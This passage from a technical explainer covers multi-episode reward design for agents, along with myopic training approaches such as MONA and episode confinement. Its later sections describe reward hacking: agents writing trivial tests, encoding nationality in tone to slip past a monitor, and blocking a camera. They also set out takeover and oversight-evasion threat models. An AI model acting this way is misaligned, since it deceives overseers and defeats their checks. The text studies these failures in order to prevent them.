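Over a series, these rewards add up to F at the end minus F at the start, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. The agent can't change the starting value, so it maximizes the total by making the final F as high as possible. If training discounts later rewards by γ, the reward should be γF(after) − F(before) so that the values in between still cancel.

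Grady and colleagues built the KellyBench reward this way, with the logarithm of the bankroll as F. If a bankroll goes from £100 to £110 and then to £99, the two rewards are +0.095 and −0.105. They add up to −0.010, which is the logarithm of 0.99. In a score that only counted winning and losing days, the two days would cancel out despite the £1 loss.

In snooker, F can be the chance of winning the match, so a frame earns a larger reward when it matters more to the match result.

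If training rewards each episode only for its own change in F, it isn't enough for those changes to add up correctly. In the button example, the agent still learns to press if F is just the running total of points. F also has to subtract any penalty the agent has incurred but not yet received, and more generally it has to value the situation each episode leaves for later ones. The ideal F is the expected final outcome from the current position, which a backgammon match table and the prediction network in Suphx both estimate. In KellyBench, the logarithm of wealth is enough because a bet affects later matchdays only through the bankroll; the agent sees every match result whether or not it bets.

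Often no good F is available. It's hard to say how much a tidier codebase will be worth over the next ten fixes, or how much harm a small change in a user's habits will do in a year. A developer can train a model to predict the final outcome, as the developers of Suphx did, but this requires many completed series with known results, and the agent may learn to exploit the model's errors. Knowledge is especially hard to value because it is useful only if the agent later uses it. In such cases the developer can use the results of the later episodes instead of an estimate.

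### Giving a failed attempt credit for a later success

*RL²* (2016) is the basic form of *meta-reinforcement learning*. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over a whole series of episodes. Within a series, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only through what it remembers.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to language-model agents with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three episodes at the same task, each from the same starting state, and stops as soon as it succeeds. After a failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read in the next episode. The return for an action is

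G = rest of this episode's reward + γ × next episode's reward + γ² × the one after

Here γ is the discount between episodes, which is separate from the discount on rewards within an episode. It was 0.6 in the main experiments. Suppose the agent fails twice and then succeeds, earning a reward of 1. Ignoring the discount within episodes, the actions in the three episodes get returns of 0.36, 0.6 and 1, while ordinary training would give them 0, 0 and 1. A failed attempt that uncovers something useful can therefore get part of the credit for the later success, though less than it would have earned by succeeding immediately.

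Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site. For each task, LaMer used eight trials of three episodes, and ordinary training used 24 independent attempts, so both methods learned from the same number of attempts. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved:

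| Task | Ordinary, first try | LaMer, first try | Ordinary, within three tries | LaMer, within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Within three tries, LaMer gained about 12, 19 and 14 points. (The paper's abstract assigns the last two gains to the wrong tasks.) On the first try, it was 8 points worse at Minesweeper and 6 at WebShop. This makes sense if the agent has learned to use its first attempt to gather information, but a user who can try only once would be better off with ordinary training on those two tasks. The environment also signaled whether the agent had succeeded and undid every failed attempt, which is often impossible in real work.

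Ordinary training made the agent repeat nearly the same moves on each attempt, while the LaMer agent kept more variety. The LaMer agent also did better on kinds of household task that neither agent had trained on, solving 81% of one kind compared with 58% for the ordinarily trained agent. Reflection without training made almost no difference. In Sokoban, the untrained model solved 12.1% of tasks within three tries with reflections and 12.9% without them.

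The result also depends on what the agent carries forward from earlier attempts. LaMer normally kept both the reflections and the full record of those attempts, but keeping only the reflections worked better on all three tasks and raised the Minesweeper result from 74.4% to 80.5%. Keeping only the record gave just 34.8% in Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give shorter and more focused guidance.

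### Rewarding improvement

LaMer rewards success in every episode. A user may care only about how well the agent does once it has adapted, for example after a few games against a new opponent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward each episode for its improvement over the one before:

reward for episode n = result of episode n − result of episode n − 1

This is the difference formula again, with the latest result as F, so the rewards for a series add up to the last episode's result. They add up this way only without discounting. The experiments used LaMer's discount of 0.6, so the first episode's result still has a weight of 0.4.

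MAGE had the highest final success rates on most tasks, including 100% on WebShop and 77.3% in Sokoban, where its first-episode rate was 40.6%. In noughts and crosses against a computer opponent, it won 67% of final games, compared with 60% for LaMer and 41% for GiGPO.

LaMer compared less favorably with ordinary GiGPO training in the MAGE experiments than in its own paper, reaching 70.3% on WebShop and 68.8% in Sokoban against GiGPO's 79.7% and 71.9%. Both papers used Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let the model reason before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned reasoning off, which may have changed how much room there was for improvement. Neither paper's main results table has margins of error. Together, the papers provide decent evidence that training over several attempts can help, but weak evidence for any particular form of the reward.

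### When exploring means giving up reward

Training on the total over a series can also fail to teach exploration when exploration is clearly worthwhile. In the two-lever example, the best plan is to try the unknown lever and then keep the better one, for an average total of 1.3. A new agent won't follow the second half of that plan reliably. If it uses what it learned correctly with probability q, its average total is

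0.5 + 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.8 + 0.5q

Pulling the safe lever twice gives 1.2, so exploring does better on average only if q is above 0.8. An untrained agent chooses almost at random, so exploring lowers its total. During training it therefore learns to stop exploring before it has learned to use what it finds, and after that it gets no more practice at this.

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) show that an agent can fail to learn to explore when exploring means giving up reward. In one task, an agent had 100 pulls on a set of levers. The first lever always gave a reward of 0.5. The average reward across the other levers was zero, but the best of them gave more than 0.5. Four of five *RL²* runs learned to pull only the first lever, for a total of exactly 50, and the average over all five was 56.1. When Norman and Clune cut the first lever's reward to zero, so that exploring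 no longer meant giving up reward, *RL²* learned to explore well.

The paper's method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries only to do well in the current episode. The other explores, and is rewarded for how well the first policy does afterwards, regardless of the reward from its own episode. A search then finds the best number of episodes to explore before switching to the first policy. First-Explore averaged 127.7 on the levers, slightly more than two standard algorithms designed for such problems. In a maze where most prizes were harmful, it averaged 0.47, where the maximum possible was at most 0.64. Every *RL²* run learned to avoid the prizes and scored zero.

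A policy that explores without regard to its losses is a poor choice where mistakes are dangerous. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that makes harmful mistakes while exploring in a real kitchen. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the exploring policy's reward.

Sometimes agents explore without any credit for later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model on repeated lever problems and found that removing that credit did not appreciably reduce performance. Their explanation is that an agent unsure which lever is best tends to vary its choices, and so gathers information by accident. In a grid maze, where exploring takes a deliberate series of moves, the credit raised performance from 0.41 to 0.67, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

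The agent's memory mattered more. When Rentschler and Roberts cut it from 1,024 tokens to 64, the maze score fell to zero. The score also fell to about zero when the maze changed after nearly every episode, because the agent then had nothing useful to remember. Their training data came from random actions, so it included plenty of exploration regardless of the agent's current preferences. This may be why the agent avoided the failure seen in *RL²*.

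### Different tasks in the same environment

Most users bring different tasks that share an environment, such as one company's records or one codebase, rather than the same task repeatedly. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on series of such tasks. After each task, the agent rewrites a short note about the environment, and it sees that note at the start of the next task. The return for each task and each rewrite of the note is the average reward of the current and later tasks.

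One type of environment is a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The four controls are labelled A to D, and their directions change from one environment to the next. The agent can't know the directions in advance, which limits how well it can do on its first task. Training raised success on the first task from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The benefit of three tasks' experience therefore grew from about 10 percentage points to 31.

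Chen and colleagues chose tasks that an agent couldn't solve reliably without information from earlier ones. They warn that if an agent can earn full marks on each task without that information, training on series may turn into ordinary training that uses more resources. Before joining tasks together, a developer should check that a strong agent does better on later tasks when it has seen the earlier ones.

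### Training in unbroken sessions

A second reason to train on series is to keep the agent from getting worse during a session. Froger and colleagues, who measured the sequential gap described earlier, tried to close it with a method they call Seq-RL. They applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B, the smaller model whose success on coding tasks fell by 20 points in unbroken sessions.

Seq-RL first lets the untrained model work through a series of smartphone tasks until the session holds about 100,000 tokens of history. The model fails about three quarters of these tasks, so the history contains plenty of real mistakes. Froger and colleagues save this session and start eight separate continuations from it, each with the same six further tasks. Training changes the model only for what it does in those six tasks. The reward for each task except the last is

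R = 0.85 × own result + 0.15 × average result of the later tasks

The last task gets its own result alone. A result here is mostly success or failure, with a small allowance for partly correct actions.

Training used only smartphone tasks, but the clearest improvement came on coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which the model had not seen in this training. The table includes two control experiments that separate the long history from the series of tasks:

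| Further training | Success in separate sessions | Success in one session | Sequential gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six-task series without a prior history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six-task series after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Seq-RL left a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 after ordinary training on the same tasks. Training on single tasks that started from a long history did almost as well, even though it gave no credit for later tasks, so most of the recovery came from practising with a long history. However, the agent trained on a series of tasks wrote 41% fewer tokens per coding task than the one trained on single tasks with a long history.

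When Froger and colleagues removed the reward for later results from Seq-RL, success in one session fell by 2.9 points on coding and by 2.4 and 1.7 points on the two sets of smartphone tasks. The confidence intervals overlap, and they call this limited evidence. After a long history, this version also scored 2.2 points below the agent trained on single tasks, which had no reward for later results either, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

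The long history may have helped by leaving the model more room to improve. Muse Glimmer-30B was already good at the training tasks in fresh sessions, where its average reward rose only from 0.537 to 0.555. When the same tasks followed a long history, its average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443. The trained agent also went back to checking its work. On coding tasks in one session, it spent 2.7 turns per task on testing, up from 1.1.

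### How much the later episodes count

The reward formula offers another explanation for why later credit added so little in Seq-RL. An action that raises the current task's result by 1 point pays off unless it lowers the average of all later results by more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 points. A developer can check any such formula by applying it to the button. The table shows how much a press in the first of six episodes changes that episode's return, if the agent's later choices stay the same:

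| How training calculates the return | Effect of pressing |
|---|---|
| Own score only | +1 |
| Own score plus all later scores | −9 |
| LaMer's formula, discount 0.6 | −5 |
| Average of own and later scores, as in *Connect the Dots* | −1.5 |
| Seq-RL's formula | +0.55 |

Seq-RL's formula would still teach the agent to press. The penalty of 10 lowers the average of the five later episodes by 2, which the formula's weight of 0.15 reduces to only 0.3. With six episodes, the formula discourages pressing only in the fifth. This isn't necessarily a fault, since ordinary tasks rarely do such damage to later ones. But giving some credit for later episodes may not be enough to prevent a large, isolated harm.

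*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) varies the span of credit in a task small enough that the best policy can be calculated exactly. The agent has to identify a hidden target. Before answering, it can call tools that return uncertain evidence, with a penalty for each call. The steps are tool calls within one episode, but there is the same choice about how much a later result should count towards an earlier action.

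When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the final outcome, the agent's choices were closest to those of the optimal planner. Rewarding each tool call for its immediate progress instead made its choices closest to a short-sighted rule of choosing whichever tool most improves the next answer. This rule fails when tools are useful only in combination. For example, if two tests together would settle a diagnosis but neither alone would change a doctor's best guess, a doctor following the rule would have no reason to order the first.

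Wu and colleagues then also gave each call credit for later progress, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1. The agent switched from the short-sighted rule to the planner's choices when the discount was between 0.5 and 0.7. In some test situations the reward still favoured a wrong choice until the discount reached about 0.95, although raising it beyond that made little difference to behaviour. These thresholds come from one artificial task and would differ elsewhere. A small pretrained language model, given the task in ordinary words, showed the same contrast between immediate and final rewards.

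Wu and colleagues trained another agent with a reward at every step, and it still planned, so frequent rewards alone weren't the problem. These rewards were built from differences that cancel in the same way as the changes in F. Step rewards can make learning easier without making the agent short-sighted, as long as training counts all of them and they add up to the right total.

### Noise and computing time

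Crediting an action with the results of later episodes makes training noisier because the action's return then includes the luck of those episodes. If the results of single episodes vary independently with variance V, the sum of n results has variance nV. A developer who joins six episodes and counts them equally therefore needs about six times as many runs to measure one action's effect on its own episode with the same precision. With a discount of 0.6, the variance is at most 1.56 times that of a single episode, however long the series is. Seq-RL's formula adds less than 1% because it gives later results so little weight.

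The choice of comparison group can also add or remove noise. Chen and colleagues compare each task only with others at the same position in the series, so an easy third task doesn't make every agent's choices on it look good. Froger and colleagues use one average for all six positions. Training was unstable in Chen and colleagues' early experiments until they rebalanced the weight of good and bad examples, but they don't attribute the instability to assigning credit across more episodes.

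Series also take longer to run, because the second episode can't start until the first has finished. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary methods with the same number of attempts. Seq-RL used about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for training on single tasks and 19,000 for training on single tasks that follow a long history. The last option gave most of the improvement for about a quarter more computing time than ordinary single-task training. Some of the waiting can be avoided. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a system for training research agents that updates the part that writes reflections while other attempts are still running.

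The model's context window is another limit. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained only on fairly short interactions because its base model could take in just 32,000 tokens. Short notes or reflections use less of the window than full records, and they also worked better in the LaMer experiments.

### How many episodes to join

A series should be long enough for an action's later effects to appear. In one of Norman and Clune's tasks, exploring for one episode loses more reward than the next three episodes can recover. An agent trained on series of four episodes would learn never to explore, which is correct for four episodes but could be wrong for a user who plans to run a hundred. When harm carries over in files or records, the paired tests described earlier can measure how many tasks it lasts.

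A series of fixed length also has a known last episode, which causes the same problem as the last day of a simulated business. Rentschler and Roberts avoided this by ending each series at random.

If late effects are large but long series cost too much, saved histories are a good compromise. The developer runs a long series once, saves the state at several points, and trains the agent on short continuations from each. The agent practises dealing with the consequences of a long history, but gets credit only for what happens in the continuation. A later section discusses safety reasons for keeping the continuations short.

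### Memory without retraining

If only information carries over between episodes, the developer may not need to train the agent at all. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a complete log of what they had seen and done, which they could search by writing code. Each agent played five games in a row of NetHack, a dungeon game where death ends the episode. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win. Averaged over repeated runs, GPT-5.6's best score in five games was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3's was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

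In the first game, when agents had no earlier games to draw on, the log gave only a modest advantage. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from remembering earlier games. All five games used the same random seed, so agents may have partly remembered the dungeon rather than learned to play better.

How much a log helps depends on how well the agent can search it. In a separate set of puzzle games, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and a full set of tools, 23.1% with the log when it could only read files, and 24.0% without a log. Weaker models may gain nothing from memory alone. In the MAGE experiments, Qwen3-4B solved none of the WebShop tasks with either of two memory systems, while ordinary training raised its success rate to between 71% and 80%.

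For a capable model, a searchable log is a sensible first step because it takes little work and is easy to remove. If the agent has the information it needs but still uses it badly, the next easiest step is training it on episodes that follow long histories. Crediting actions for results in later episodes is worth the effort mainly when the agent has to give something up now for a later result and no one can value that result in advance.

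## Deciding when to keep training short-sighted

Some safety researchers think it is dangerous to reward an agent for later results, because this teaches it to plan for them, and it may find a harmful plan that its overseers don't understand. They would reward each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of how much it will help later. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but mainly through steps that make sense to the overseer.

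### Why long-run rewards can be risky

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the developer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on hacks that require at least two steps. For example, an agent might write weak tests and then a bad program that passes them. These hacks are hard to catch because each step can look acceptable, and an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

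Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only if they can notice the hacking. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward is only a rough measure of what the developer wants, a strange strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the measure, and people may not be able to tell which.

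Penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detects can make the remaining misbehaviour harder to see. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts emailing malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If the developer penalises the detected cases and keeps rewarding profit, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step of training goes as follows:

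1. The agent acts, for example by sending a message or writing a program.
2. The environment may give an immediate reward.
3. An overseer estimates how much the action improves later prospects, without seeing what it actually led to.
4. Training adds the two numbers and uses the total to reinforce or discourage that action alone.

The two methods therefore train on different quantities:

ordinary return = reward now + all later rewards

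MONA return = reward now + overseer's approval

A developer can implement this by splitting each recorded run into single-step episodes, adding the approval to each reward, and running an ordinary training algorithm. A step can also be a whole episode, such as one support conversation. In that case, per-episode training is already short-sighted in the right way, so the developer only has to add the approval.

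Approval serves the same purpose as the progress measure F in the previous section, but the estimate comes from an overseer. A network that learns F from the agent's final results will give a high value to any situation that tends to lead to a successful hack, whereas an overseer will rate that situation highly only if they expect it to lead to something good.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because these don't affect the total it is trained on. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for example by making a bad action sound sensible. MONA also doesn't protect against harm that the overseer fails to foresee, such as an unexpected later penalty in the button example.

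### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each episode in those two had two steps, and both methods used the same rewards.

In the coding environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training also rewarded the agent's test-writing for the program's later success, so the agent learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles and every triangle in the tests is isosceles, a program that always answers "yes" passes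 them all.

Across ten training runs per method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on independent tests. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

In the loan environment, the agent first summarised an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. Each decision earned +1 or −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

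The MONA agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. They described income only just above expenses as "a very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and "very little disposable income" for an otherwise identical English one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

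The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network agent:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
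|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

The ordinary figure may not be typical. Farquhar and colleagues showed the run with the highest measured reward out of three, and only two of the three learned the hack. The approval was also unusually good, because they calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended.

MONA gave up measured reward in all three environments, including up to 0.6 points per loan decision and the point for the second box. But the developers didn't want the agent to earn this reward. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a more important drawback, the loss of good strategies that an overseer fails to appreciate.

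In theory, if the approval equals the expected reward from letting an expert take over after the current step, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on each of the expert's choices. If the approval assumes perfect play afterwards, the agent plays perfectly too. If a human gives the approval, though, the agent would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's, whose value surprised everyone.

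### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a frozen model make the decision from each summary and using that model's score as the approval. The summary's tone swayed the frozen model, so the agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again.

The MONA paper suggests several sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. An overseer could approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. The overseer could instead judge how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task. This is less restrictive, and the paper expects it to be the right choice in many cases. A research team or prediction market could make better forecasts, but traders who spotted a hidden nationality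 cue might simply predict a high score without flagging the cue as unwanted. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and using the real final result turns MONA back into ordinary training.

This conflicts with the hindsight ratings described earlier, which Liang and colleagues used to stop chatbots from earning good ratings with false claims. Farquhar and colleagues object that a judge who sees outcomes can reward a multi-step hack. They would keep foresight and deal with misleading replies in other ways. Hindsight seems better when the agent can't affect the evidence, as when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, and foresight seems better when the agent could make a bad outcome look good.

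Having humans approve every step would be expensive, so a practical version would probably need a model to predict their approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of a hack. The predicted approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

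This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to hack. In addition, one classifier had to learn what a hack looks like, whereas MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognise one.

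### Confining an agent to one episode

A less restrictive approach is to let an agent plan freely within an episode but give it no stake in what happens afterwards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worked out a theoretical design for this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They were concerned that a very capable agent maximising all its future reward would gain from seizing control of whatever supplies the reward.

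Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types back observations and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive zero reward. The agent maximises reward only in the current episode. Those rewards are settled before it can affect the outside world, so power outside the room can't increase them.

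In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions. The probability of this is higher when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions, and it falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

It is difficult to make sure that the agent understands its situation correctly. The computer keeps rewards in its memory, so the agent might believe that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience can't rule this out.

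Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to

βˡ, with β between 0 and 1

With β = 0.1, ten extra cells make a model ten billion times less likely at the start. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that also tracks events outside. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the penalty to the number of internal states in a model's program, which could otherwise serve as extra memory.

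They prove that, with a small enough β, the agent will almost certainly end up using only models in which its reward doesn't depend on the outside effects of its current actions. The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include the truth about the world and about how the mentor behaves. This requires so many hypotheses that nobody could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside effects do influence the current reward needs more memory than the true model.
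- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room before the door opens.

To check the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, and found that these agents used more memory in larger environments. This is only loosely relevant, because the agents didn't have to separate a room from the world around it. The guarantee also covers only the agent's eventual behaviour, which is why the title of the post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* includes "asymptotically", although the post suggests that the agent would be unambitious throughout its life.

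Within the episode, the agent still benefits from convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can safely experiment with this kind of failure, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room, but they reply that it can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This answers threats reasonably well, but an operator who has come to believe a bad proposal has no reason to do nothing.

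Most deployed agents also aren't confined to a sealed room. A coding agent with internet access can change the outside world before its reward arrives, so outside power can still be useful to it even if its rewards stop at the episode boundary.

### Objections to short-sighted training

MONA requires someone to predict consequences that ordinary training can observe. After an agent sends an important email, for example, an ordinary trainer can wait for the answer before giving a reward. Supporters reply that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, and that overseers can take their time and use AI assistants. The overseers' forecasts don't have to be perfect. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval and could still get good performance without hacking, although the agent then needed credit for more than one step. These replies are fairly convincing for work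 that experts understand, but much less so when the aim is to discover something no expert would have predicted.

Training on approval can also bring back the long-run aims that short-sighted training was supposed to remove. An agent rewarded over a long period for collecting berries has reason to acquire land and avoid being switched off. An agent trained on approval will learn the same habits if its overseer approves any action they expect to produce more berries. For any reward function, there is an approval function that makes the same behaviour optimal. It scores each action by the total reward expected if the agent takes that action and acts optimally from then on.

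Supporters of short-sighted training reply that a person would refuse to approve an attempted takeover, however good the expected results, and that a dangerous plan would need approval at every step. Critics answer that these approvals aren't independent, because an agent that misleads the overseer once may get every step approved. The protection that short-sighted training gives people is therefore limited by the quality of the overseer's judgement.

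Hiding information from the overseer can limit manipulation, but it also makes the overseer's forecasts worse. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve the plan, but an overseer who doesn't read it can't predict the book's effects. If the overseer rejects any plan with uncertain effects, the agent can do only things with obvious and immediate benefits.

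Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. To predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve, the agent may have to reason about distant consequences, and the training doesn't force it to be indifferent to them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive, and the next section covers evidence that short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Developers can also undo the restriction by accident. If they train a hundred agents on short-term rewards and keep the one with the highest year-end profit, they are again selecting for long-run results.

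Finally, a developer who gives up long-run credit may lose business to one who doesn't. This matters less when the score is easy to game. In the coding experiment, for example, the MONA agent scored lower but wrote better programs. But when the final result accurately measures success, a rival's agent may find profitable strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. A careful developer is then at a real disadvantage, and may not be willing to stay there unless rivals accept the same limits.

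### Choosing between long and short credit

Let G be the value of the good strategies that an overseer would miss, q the chance that long credit teaches a harmful plan that nobody detects, and H the cost of that plan. Other things being equal, long credit is worth using if

G > q × H

The trouble is that q is almost impossible to estimate from past incidents, because undetected plans don't appear in the records. It is easier to limit H, for example by keeping the agent in a simulator or restricting how much money it can spend. These features of a task help to decide:

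| Feature | Favours long credit | Favours short credit with a far-sighted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Measures success exactly, as in a backgammon match | Leaves out something important, such as honesty towards suppliers |
| Good steps | Experts often can't recognise them in advance | Experts can recognise them before the outcome is known |
| Agent's influence | It can't affect the scoring | It can affect its own tests, monitors or judges |
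| Worst undetected harm | Small or reversible | Large or permanent |
| Timing | Results arrive soon enough to use in training | Results take months or years |

The worst harm the agent could do and its influence over its own scoring matter most. If both are minor, the methods in the previous section are usually the better choice. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most hacks before they did much damage. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

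Before choosing short credit, a developer can ask overseers to rate individual steps from old runs without showing them how the runs ended. If the ratings don't predict the final results at all, training on them will probably produce a weak agent. But the developer shouldn't keep adjusting the overseers' instructions until the ratings match the results, because that would gradually reintroduce outcome-based rewards.

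There is also a middle option, which is to credit an action for the next M steps and use the overseer's approval for everything after that:

return = rewards over the next M steps + approval of the position reached

This suits the saved histories described in the previous section, because the overseer can judge the state in which each short continuation leaves the files, accounts or customers. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but made hacking more common. The pattern doesn't always hold. In a small example constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91. A developer should therefore start with a small M, increase it gradually, and check for hacks at each length.

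If experts can't judge the steps and an undetected failure would be very harmful, neither kind of credit is safe enough. The developer can divide the work into smaller steps that people can judge, or leave the decisions to people.

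## Checking whether an agent pursues reward beyond the episode

Rewarding an agent only within single episodes removes one reason for it to plan for later ones, but the developer still has to check what the trained agent does. A trading agent that gives up a little profit today for more next week may benefit its owner, but a language model that gives up some of its own reward now for more later could hide a fault from its developers so that it can keep exploiting it, or help other copies of itself get past the developers' checks.

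Several things can lead training on single episodes to produce an agent that pursues reward beyond the episode. Developers may add an outer loop that compares whole agents and keeps the best, and this loop can favour behaviour that the inner training discourages. A language model may also start with a broad concept of itself, because much of the text it learned from describes a model as one thing with one name, not as millions of separate conversations. If it begins to pursue reward, it may then count the rewards of every copy. A long-term goal can also survive training because it never reduces the agent's reward.

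### How an outer loop undoes short-sighted training

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments, which they called unit tests, to find out which training methods teach an agent to invest in its own future. In one of them, the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
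| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and costs a full point in the next, so this is the button example with smaller numbers. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The developer in this story wants a short-sighted agent, so an agent passes the test by defecting.

The learner had a single parameter, which set its chance of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and a discount rate of zero. It learned to defect almost every time.

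They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short.

The outer loop didn't look far ahead. It ranked the learners by their reward in a single round, the last one before each ranking. But a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the round before as well. If a learner defects with a steady probability q, its expected reward in any round is

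(1 − q) − ½(1 − q) − ½ = −q/2

The first term is the point it gets if it cooperated last time, and the second is what it loses by cooperating now. A learner does better in any round by defecting, so the inner training pushes q up, but the learner with the lowest q has the highest reward on average, so the ranking pushes q down. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, whose behavior then spreads through copying.

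Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments that separated the possible causes. In the first, an outer loop maximised the total reward over several rounds. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one round, which confirms that a longer horizon in the outer loop can also undo short-sighted training.

The second experiment had no outer loop and again set the discount rate to zero. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This happens because an agent that mostly repeats its last action samples the payoffs in the table unevenly. Its defections mostly follow other defections and earn −0.5, while its cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0. If it defects during a cooperative spell, it earns +0.5 and may switch to defecting, but a run of defections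 soon lowers its estimate for defecting again. So setting the discount rate to zero is not enough to make an agent short-sighted.

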